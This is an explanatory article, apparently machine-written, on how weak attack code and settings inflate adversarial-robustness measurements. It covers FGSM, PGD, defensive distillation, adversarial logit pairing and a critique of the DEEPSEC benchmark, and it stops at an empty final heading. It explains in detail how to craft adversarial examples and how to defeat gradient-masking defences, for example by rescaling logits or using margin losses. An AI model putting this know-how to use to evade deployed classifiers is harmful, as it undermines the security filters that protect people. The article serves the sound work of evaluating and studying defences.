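# How weak implementations of attacks and defences distort measurements of adversarial robustness

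## What a robustness figure measures and how weak code distorts it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. By 2014 researchers knew that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly. An input changed in this way, within a stated limit, is called an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are a security problem for spam filters and malware scanners, which attackers try to evade, and they also suggest that models have not learned quite what their test scores imply.

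Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences, but only a handful have lived up to their claims, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). Much of the problem is measurement. To test a defence, its inventors run an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples, and report the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A high share can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack searched badly, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

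### The budget, the attacker's knowledge and the loss

An attack needs a limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, because an attacker who may change anything can swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog. A common measure for images is the ℓ∞ norm, under which the attacker may change every pixel but none by more than ε. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can store.

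An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, all its trained weights and how any defence works. Real attackers often know less, but evaluations usually assume white-box access because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse isn't guaranteed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that nobody should count on keeping a defence's method secret.

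A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how badly the model did on an input. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. White-box access makes this easy because the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and how steeply.

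### Two attacks, step by step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The method works because small changes to many inputs add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the change shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. A deep network is only roughly linear near any given input, so FGSM only approximates the worst change.

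Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one large step with many small ones and corrects its direction as it goes. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is projection, which brings the point back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The paper's formula has x inside the gradient, where the formula here has x_t. That is surely shorthand, but a programmer who copied it literally would take every step in the same direction as the first. After enough steps from the unaltered input, the attack would reach exactly the FGSM answer, but by computing forty gradients instead of one.

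As a procedure PGD runs like this, and nearly every line offers a chance to go wrong.

1. Choose a starting point within the budget, normally at random. Code that always starts from the unaltered input may begin on a flat or misleading patch of the loss, and even a random start can be unlucky.
2. Feed the current point to the model and compute the loss. The loss has to be one whose increase leads to wrong answers, and the model has to be the whole defended model, awkward parts included.
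3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A component without a usable derivative can silently return zeros.
4. Multiply the sign of the gradient by α and add the result to the current point. If α is too large, the search overshoots.
5. Project: clip each pixel to within ε of the original image, and then to the range of valid pixel values. Errors of scale arise here, because some code stores pixels as numbers from 0 to 1 and some from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 on the second scale is about 0.031 on the first.
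6. Go back to line 2 until the attack has taken n steps. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so an attack with those settings never touches two thirds of a budget of 0.3.
7. Return a point. It should be any point along the path that fooled the model. Some programs return the last point, even when an earlier one had succeeded and a later step had walked away from it.
8. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful on this input if any restart succeeded.

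FGSM is lines 2 to 5, run once from the unaltered input with α = ε.

The choice of loss in line 2 matters because cross-entropy can be higher on an input the model classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. Suppose that one allowed change to an input leaves the right class with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each, while another leaves the right class with 0.45 and a single wrong class with 0.50. The first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the model err. An attack that selects the change with the highest loss will therefore miss the adversarial example. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) contains a three-class network built to show this effect. An attack can instead minimise the margin between the logit of the right class and the largest logit among the wrong classes. This margin is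 negative exactly when the model errs.

An attack's settings affect the measured robustness a good deal, even when the code has no bugs. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and 91.8% under PGD with 100. With 20 restarts, PGD lowered accuracy to 90.4% with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100. The strongest of these attacks therefore caused about three times as many new errors as FGSM on the same network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. All of these measurements are correct, so a paper that reported only the FGSM figures would have contained no false statement.

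### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Researchers want to know a model's true robust accuracy, R, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. An experiment gives the measured robust accuracy, M, which is the share the model still classifies correctly after one particular attack. M cannot be lower than R, because each adversarial example proves that the model fails on that input, and anyone can check this by running the model on the example. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an input, either none exists or the attack missed it, so M can be higher than R.

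This makes robustness unlike most things measured in machine learning. Ordinary test accuracy is an average over a sample, so it can be too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the error under attack always makes the model look safer, so testing on more images does not correct it. They called the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. If risk is the fraction of wrong answers, obscurity is M − R. For one published defence, PixelDefend, a different search method cut measured accuracy from 75% to below 10%, so its obscurity to the original attack was more than 65 percentage points.

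Simple arithmetic sometimes shows that a reported robustness figure is too high. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only with FGSM. At this ε, an attacker can change each pixel by more than half the range from black to white, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so a classifier can do no better than guess.

The bound holds only if the attack stays within the budget. A projection bug that lets pixels change by more than ε can push M below R, making the defence look worse than it is. This bug is easier to catch than the others because anybody can measure the distance between the adversarial example and the original.

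### One figure, two unknowns

How far M lies above R depends on two things, and a short derivation separates them. Let A be the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Leaving an input unchanged is one of the allowed changes, so every input that counts towards R also counts towards A. The difference, A − R, is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that have an adversarial example within the budget. Call these the breakable inputs, and let the find rate q be the share of them for which the attack succeeds. After the attack the model still gets right all the robust inputs, plus the breakable ones that the attack missed:

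M = R + (1 − q)(A − R)

With q = 1 the measurement is exact. With q = 0 the attack does nothing and M equals A.

Suppose a hypothetical defence has A = 90% and R = 0, so every input it classifies correctly can be broken. An attack that finds adversarial examples for half of these inputs gives M = 0 + 0.5 × 90% = 45%. A better defence has A = 85% and R = 40%, and is tested with an attack that finds every adversarial example, so M = 40%. The first defence would lead the second by five percentage points in a table of results, even though it has no robustness.

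The figure of 45% alone cannot reveal the mistake, because one equation cannot determine both R and q. With A known to be 90%, the figure fits R = 0 and q = 0.5, R = 30% and q = 0.75, or R = 45% and q = 1. By the same formula, the error from a weak attack, M − R, is (1 − q)(A − R). For a given find rate, it therefore grows with the number of breakable inputs and is largest for the worst defences.

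Running the same attack on every defence does not fix this either, because q depends on both the attack and the model. This can be seen directly for a few small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated a network and its budget into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, then gave these to a solver that either produces an adversarial example or proves that none exists. If the solver finishes on every test image, R is known exactly and q can be calculated from the formula. The table covers four MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, each trained for the budget in its row. The accuracies come from Tjeng and colleagues' published error rates, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

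| Budget ε | A | M under PGD | R | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

At the smallest budget, PGD overstates robustness by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is negligible. At the largest, it misses more than 40% of the breakable images and overstates robustness by nearly ten points. These errors arose without sabotage. Tjeng and colleagues describe their PGD as a strong attack and used it as the baseline for their own method.

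Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD missed. These were mostly images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget, where it takes up little of the space that a random start can land in. PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Restarts help because they give it more chances to do so. If a random start has a 10% chance of landing in such a region, a single run fails 90% of the time, but twenty independent runs all fail only about 12% of the time. The finding also suggested to them that a network could be made to look robust without being robust, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget.

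Better attack code closes part of the gap. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compares measured accuracy with verified bounds on networks of the same kind, with the bounds obtained by the same solver technique. Compensating for three known weaknesses of PGD changed measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points and, in the best case, brought it within 0.46 points of the verified bound. These are small corrections on small, well-behaved networks. Exact verification of the full MNIST test set took Tjeng and colleagues about ten hours on networks of modest size, and most models in use have no verified bound to compare against. For those models q is unknown, and anyone defending a robustness claim has to show by other means that q was close to 1.

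### The same doubt about attacks

*cleverhans v0.1* (2016) explains that its developers built CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, because results obtained with different people's attack code are not comparable. A good result may come from a robust model, or it "may merely indicate a weak implementation" of the attack. A decade later, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper mainly about another subject, still warns that adversarial robustness is "often improperly quantified".

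Researchers who invent attacks often test them on their own implementations of published defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that when a researcher proposes a new attack, it is hard to tell whether the attack is strong or the researcher implemented the defence badly. This was one of their reasons for holding a contest in which independent teams attacked each other's entries.

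An attack succeeds on a share q(A − R)/A of the inputs that the model classifies correctly, so a high success rate can come from a high q or from a low R. Suppose that a defence has accuracy A = 85% and robust accuracy R = 40%, and that a hasty copy has the same A but an R of only 10%. An attack that finds a share q = 0.8 of the vulnerable inputs succeeds on 42% of the correctly classified inputs of the original and on 71% of those of the copy. Although the attack is the same in both cases, its inventor will report a large advance, and readers will conclude that the defence is weaker than it is.

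Copying a defence well takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers who re-examined a group of defences from the 2018 ICLR conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Because a conference paper rarely has room for every detail of training, Carlini and colleagues urge inventors of defences to publish their code and the trained model. The published model lets others test the defence itself, whereas an adversarial example against somebody's copy is, strictly, evidence only about the copy.

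### Three causes of a weak attack

When M turns out to have been far too high, it is usually for one of three reasons. The first is faulty code that does not carry out the algorithm it is named after. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tied six kinds of failure to particular lines of a general attack algorithm much like the list above. It found the error in line 7, returning the last point instead of the best, in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries. Implementations of the same attack still differ. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored one attack at 90.9% of the best known result in one library and at 26% in another.

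The second cause is poor settings, where the attack code is correct but someone runs it with too few steps, a bad step size or no restarts. Pintor and colleagues cite two published defences whose inventors tested them with 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps at a common budget. They also know of a case that took a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often, which would show that the shorter run had stopped too early.

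The third cause is a sound attack that does not suit the defence. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classifying the image. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes and PGD cannot move the input, however many steps or restarts it uses. This is gradient masking, a property that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as breaking the attacker's optimiser while leaving the model's decision boundaries roughly where they were. It can arise by accident, and they note that adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, often produces it.

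An adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works, does help. Against the rounding defence, an adaptive attacker can run the model as it is but compute the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. That is nearly true, and it gives the search a direction again. A poor substitute is to delete the awkward component, attack what remains and hope that the results carry over. Pintor and colleagues found that a defence based on JPEG compression had been evaluated this way, with the attack run on the model without the compression. That is a transfer attack, computed on one model and tried on another, and its failure is little evidence of what a direct attack would do.

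In the strict sense, an attack implementation is weak only if its code is faulty or its settings are poor, because a sound version of the same attack would have found the adversarial examples it missed. An attack that is unsuited to the defence may also miss examples, even if it is implemented correctly. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. A loss function that works on most networks but stalls on one with unusually large logits could be described as either poorly tuned or unsuited to the defence, and those who published the original figure may well disagree with those who corrected it about which description fits.

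## Defensive distillation and adversarial logit pairing: attacks stopped by arithmetic and by too few steps

Defensive distillation is a training method that leaves a network with unusually large logits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the method cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on an MNIST network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a CIFAR-10 network. The attack was targeted, so it succeeded only when the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Adversarial examples still existed, but the attack couldn't find them because rounding had reduced the gradient it needed to zero.

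### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Ordinary distillation compresses a large network into a small one by training the small one on the large one's output probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. If the large network gives a handwritten digit a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, the small network learns that this 7 resembles a 1. Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness instead of compression, so they gave both networks the same architecture.

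The method relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is its probability. The ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation takes four steps.

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
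3. Train a second network on those probabilities, still at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues argued that training on ordinary labels pushes a network towards total confidence, while training on probabilities gives it a smoother function, whose output changes little when the input changes little. They derived a formula for how much each output probability responds to each pixel, and showed that for fixed logits this response shrinks as the temperature T rises. In their experiments, distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

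But because the softmax divides the logits by 100 during training, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger to fit its labels. Step 4 removes the division and leaves the large logits in place. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) added up the absolute values of all ten logits on MNIST networks. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

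### How the gradient becomes zero

Suppose that a distilled network gives the right class a logit of 500 and each of the other nine classes a logit of 0. These figures are invented, but their sum is close to the measured average. At T = 100 the softmax receives 5 and 0, so the right class gets a probability of 0.943 and each wrong class gets 0.0064. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities, minus 1 for the right class, so it is −0.057 for the right class and +0.0064 for each of the others. The attacker can multiply these numbers by each logit's response to each pixel to get a usable direction.

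At T = 1 each wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, the smallest positive one being about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores each wrong class's probability as 0 and the right class's as exactly 1. The gradient with respect to the logits is then 1 − 1 = 0 for the right class and 0 for the others, which makes the gradient with respect to every pixel zero too. This happens whenever the gap between the logits is above about 104. PGD gets stuck, as it does against a defence that rounds pixel values, although here a restart could help if it landed somewhere with a much smaller gap.

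The factor of 10³⁰ may reflect little more than large logits. Widening the gap between logits by 69 would shrink the gradient by about that factor, since e⁻⁶⁹ is about 10⁻³⁰.

None of this protects the classifier, which picks the class with the largest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which is largest, so an image that fools the network at T = 100 also fools it at T = 1. A white-box attacker can therefore divide the logits by 100, search for adversarial examples with the restored gradient, and use them against the deployed network.

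### Rescaling the logits, or doing without the softmax

Carlini and Wagner made this repair in July 2016. They started from the attack that Papernot's team had used, which changes an image two pixels at a time, setting each fully on or off. It uses gradients to pick the pair that most favours the target class at each step, with a limit of 112 changed pixels on MNIST. The attack originally used the gradients of the logits, but Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner that it had used the softmax output when testing distillation, a version that fails because its gradients vanish.

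Going back to the logits would not have been enough, because the original attack treats all changes in the logits as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has no effect on the prediction, while lowering the leading class from 10 to 0 can change it. The attack may therefore reject a useful pixel because of its side effect on a class that has no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes too.

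Carlini and Wagner instead took the gradient of the softmax after dividing the logits by T. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on distilled MNIST networks, changing 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

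Their second repair did without the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, computed the loss directly on the logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i for the altered image x′, and t is the target class. The loss falls as the target's logit approaches the largest of the other logits, and with κ = 0 it stays at zero once the target's logit is at least as large. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the others by at least κ. The formula contains no exponential, so large logits can't make the gradient underflow. The attack minimises this loss together with the size of the change to the image. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses, and cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, performed worst.

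The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on MNIST.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' test | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Same type of attack, logits divided by T | 86% | 96.4% |
| Loss computed on the logits | 100% | 100% |

The last row is less informative than it looks, because that attack has no fixed budget and can keep changing the image until it succeeds. Carlini and colleagues later advised reporting how large a change such an attack needed. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a randomly chosen target class, the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images rose from 1.76 on ordinary MNIST networks to 2.2 on distilled ones, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but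 a distance of 0.60 is still only about three brightness levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value.

Carlini and Wagner built their own copies of the defence, which were probably not weaker than the original. They had discussed their implementation with Papernot, and the old type of attack gave similar results on their copies. In the original work, the attack's success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. On the copies, the old type of attack's success also fell steeply as temperature rose. With the new attack, however, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example found.

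A transfer attack gave further evidence because it doesn't use the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, setting κ to 40 so that that network misclassified them by a wide margin. All of them also fooled the distilled network. A κ of about 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks, which suggests that distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it.

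In the same month that the defence was first broken, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood FGSM. Vanishing gradients appear to explain this, but Carlini and Wagner noted that FGSM still fails after the attacker divides the logits by T, and they could not explain why. Underflow therefore does not fully explain the failure of every attack, though the failure of single-step FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

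*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the team that invented the defence, acknowledged that attackers could now evade it and proposed a variant. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the variant adds a measure of the network's uncertainty about each input and an extra output class for adversarial examples. The defender still does not need to generate adversarial examples during training, which the team regarded as the method's main attraction. In 2018 the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* described the original defence as an example of gradient masking.

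### Adversarial logit pairing and the ten-step attack

Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, left the attacker with gradients that worked, but they led to adversarial examples slowly. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were trying to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where no earlier defence in their comparison kept more than 1.5% accuracy under strong white-box attacks. Adversarial training shows the network a picture of a cat and an altered version of it, and asks for the label "cat" both times. Nothing in the training tells the network that the second picture is a copy of the first and not simply another cat. ALP supplies this information by penalising differences between the two sets of logits:

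loss = J + λ · (1/m) · Σ_i D( f(x_i), f(x̃_i) )

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images x_i and their altered copies x̃_i. The function f gives the logits, D measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues reported that an ALP network kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. The ALP network's accuracy on unaltered images was 72%. They used only targeted attacks, following advice that untargeted attacks on ImageNet mean little because confusing similar dog breeds hardly counts as a failure. But a model that withstands attacks aimed at one chosen class may still fail against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer.

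They tried eight kinds of attack with a budget of 16/255, at most ten steps, and a step size of at most 2/255. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most 20/255, but the distance from one edge of the budget to the other is 32/255. A pixel that started near one edge could not have reached the opposite edge, even if every gradient had pointed the right way.

The amount of computation required may explain why the attack used so few steps. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and adversarial training repeats the attack on every batch. Training took about six days on 53 machines, each with one graphics processor. A final test attacks each image only once, though, so it could have used many more steps. Kannan and colleagues did warn that they had no proof that true robustness was close to their measurement, and that others might develop attacks on the method.

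### Raising the number of steps

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the accompanying evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

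With the same budget of 16/255 and a random target class for each image, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, but the attack needed more steps against the ALP network on nearly every image.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why. The ALP network's loss near an image was sometimes lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's, so an attack that took small steps to raise the loss made slow progress. They also pointed to two departures from standard adversarial training that might have weakened the defence. ALP trains partly on unaltered images, and it generates its adversarial examples by targeting a particular wrong class instead of maximising the loss.

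Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. According to the code page *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the broken network was a ResNet-v2-50 working on ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the 27.9%, which the online version of the ALP paper still reports, came from an Inception V3 network. Engstrom and colleagues therefore broke ALP as released but did not re-measure the network behind the published claim. It would be surprising if the unreleased network had fared much better, since its only published test used attacks of ten steps or fewer, but nobody outside the team could check. Kurakin and Goodfellow later joined Carlini and colleagues in urging researchers to publish the exact trained model evaluated in the paper.

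### Restarts and the shape of the loss

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more models and varied the step size and the number of restarts as well as the number of steps. One of these models was another released ALP network, for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table compares it with two networks they trained only on adversarial examples. The attack columns show accuracy under PGD with random targets and a budget of 16/255. Step sizes are in units of 1/255.

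| Network | No attack | 10 steps of 2, one start | 400 steps of 4, one start | 400 steps of 4, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ALP network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released ALP network ranks first under the ten-step attack and last under both stronger attacks. If the last column is close to true robust accuracy R, the ten-step attack's find rate q was about 59% on the released network and 63% on the one with adversarial training alone, so the attack was almost equally weak on both. It overstated the ALP network's accuracy by 28 points and the other network's by only 9, mainly because the ALP network had nearly three times as many breakable images to miss.

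Restarts mattered more for two other methods from the ALP paper. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random, unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither requires adversarial examples during training, so both need far less computation than ALP. On MNIST, the standard attack of 40 small steps left a logit-squeezing network with 70.6% accuracy. Using 200 steps, each about twenty times larger, cut this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts cut it to 5.0%. For clean logit pairing, the figures were 62.4%, 29.1% and 4.1%.

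Plots of the loss show numerous local peaks around many images. Luck mattered so much because an attack that climbs from a random point usually gets stuck on a peak that is too low. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images. A loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3, guarantees success, because the right class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. Large steps help because they can jump over the dips between peaks.

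Nobody had released models for these two methods, which need less computation, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, and these copies may have been weaker than the originals. Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% accuracy under attack for logit squeezing on MNIST, while Mosbach and colleagues measured 70.6% with the same budget, step size and number of steps. A stronger attack then reduced the copy's accuracy to 5.0%. Differences between the copy and the original can't explain this second drop, because it was measured on a single network, but the original might have ended somewhat higher than 5%.

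Mosbach and colleagues measured small gains from ALP itself when they trained networks on an even mix of clean and adversarial images. Under their strongest attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.3% without ALP and 10.5% with it, and accuracy on MNIST was 88.2% and 89.9%. When they trained only on adversarial examples, however, ALP lowered accuracy slightly on both datasets. They tested 1,000 images per model, so the 0.2-point advantage in the Tiny ImageNet table amounts to two images. They were also unsure whether the larger gains were real robustness or came from a loss surface on which their attack still failed.

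### A new loss in one case, more computation in the other

More computation could not have fixed the original test of distillation. When the gradient is exactly zero, PGD gives the same answer after 10 steps as after 10,000, so a researcher who doubled the number of steps and saw no change would have wrongly concluded that the attack had converged. The attacker had to rescale the logits or replace the loss, and to understand the defence well enough to see why this was necessary.

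With ALP the existing loss worked, and doubling the steps would probably have exposed the problem, since raising them from 20 to 100 did. The stronger attacks needed far more computation. The original test computed at most ten gradients per image in a single run, while Engstrom and colleagues computed up to 1,000, and Mosbach and colleagues computed 40,000 for their strongest Tiny ImageNet attack. On MNIST their strongest attack used two million gradients per image, compared with 40 for the standard one. Some of this computation was due to searching blindly. Later attacks adjust the step size automatically, and a later indicator flags runs that stopped before converging. The contrast with distillation is imperfect because Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size along with the number of steps and restarts, and their results don't show how much each contributed.

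Later papers continued to build on and test ALP after the re-evaluations. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) argued that the pairing penalty hinders learning the right class for a noticeable share of training images, and proposed a modified version. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) included an ALP network among its ImageNet defences. Its iterative white-box attacks took 20 steps at each budget when searching for the smallest one that would break a model. This was the same number of steps as the default that Engstrom and colleagues had found too low, though the step size grew with the budget.

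## DEEPSEC: a benchmark criticised for faulty attacks and a faulty defence

A benchmark runs many attacks against many defences under the same conditions, so its builders need a working version of every method, and a mistake in one attack can affect the results for every defence. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented such a platform, *DEEPSEC*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. It contained 16 attacks and 13 defences, many of which they had reimplemented from the published descriptions. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break defensive distillation, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), he reported at least one significant flaw in each of the five.

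He also objected to how Ling and colleagues designed their experiments. They admitted one of the coding mistakes but defended most of the design, and some of their arguments deserve an answer.

### How DEEPSEC compared attacks and defences

Ling and colleagues wanted to measure how vulnerable deep-learning models are and to compare attacks and defences on equal terms. They ran their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in four steps.

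1. Train an ordinary, undefended network on each dataset, and pick images at random to attack.
2. Run every attack on the undefended network and save the altered images.
3. Apply each defence, in many cases by retraining the network.
4. Show the saved images to each defended network and record how many it classifies correctly.

They described the setting as "non-adaptive and white-box", meaning that the attacker knows everything about the undefended network but is unaware of any defence.

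DEEPSEC concluded that most "complete" defences, which try to classify altered images correctly, can withstand some attacks but none can withstand all. In its tests, defences that retrain the network usually did better than those that don't. Detectors, which only try to flag altered images, all performed about equally well. The paper also called the defences "more or less" effective, a phrase Carlini singled out as false because most of them had 0% robustness against the best attacks then known.

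### Four attacks that succeeded too seldom

The first set of faults is in the attacks. Before testing any defence, Ling and colleagues measured how often each attack fooled the undefended network, and several of the success rates on MNIST were surprisingly low.

Carlini checked four attacks: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and is close to PGD without the random start. JSMA, which Papernot's team had used against distillation, could change up to 10% of the pixels here. The other three attacks had a budget of ε = 0.3.

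| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's code, same network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans code, same network |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

In the first two rows, DEEPSEC's FGSM found fewer than half as many adversarial examples as Carlini's on the same network. These rows are the stronger evidence, because a difference between networks can't explain the gap. The 100% figures come from other networks, which might have been somewhat easier to attack than DEEPSEC's. That seems unlikely to account for much, since an undefended MNIST network has little protection against a change of 0.3 to every pixel.

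An error this large is surprising in FGSM because the attack is a single line of arithmetic. Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% is therefore a typical result for that code and not a misprint. The 66% figure is almost five standard deviations above the average, so bad luck on one run can't explain the gap.

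The spread is odd in itself, because FGSM is deterministic and should give the same result every time on a fixed network and fixed images. If each run had used a fresh random sample of 1,000 images, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.5 points, so something else must have varied between runs. Each run may have used a newly trained network, or the code may have left on a random component meant only for training. The critique doesn't identify the cause.

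Whatever the cause, the spread weakens DEEPSEC's ranking of attacks. Ling and colleagues reported no error bars. If two attacks vary independently, each as much as FGSM did, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so one attack would need to lead the other by roughly 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Other attacks may vary less, but the published table doesn't show how much they vary.

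### PGD adversarial training with three changes

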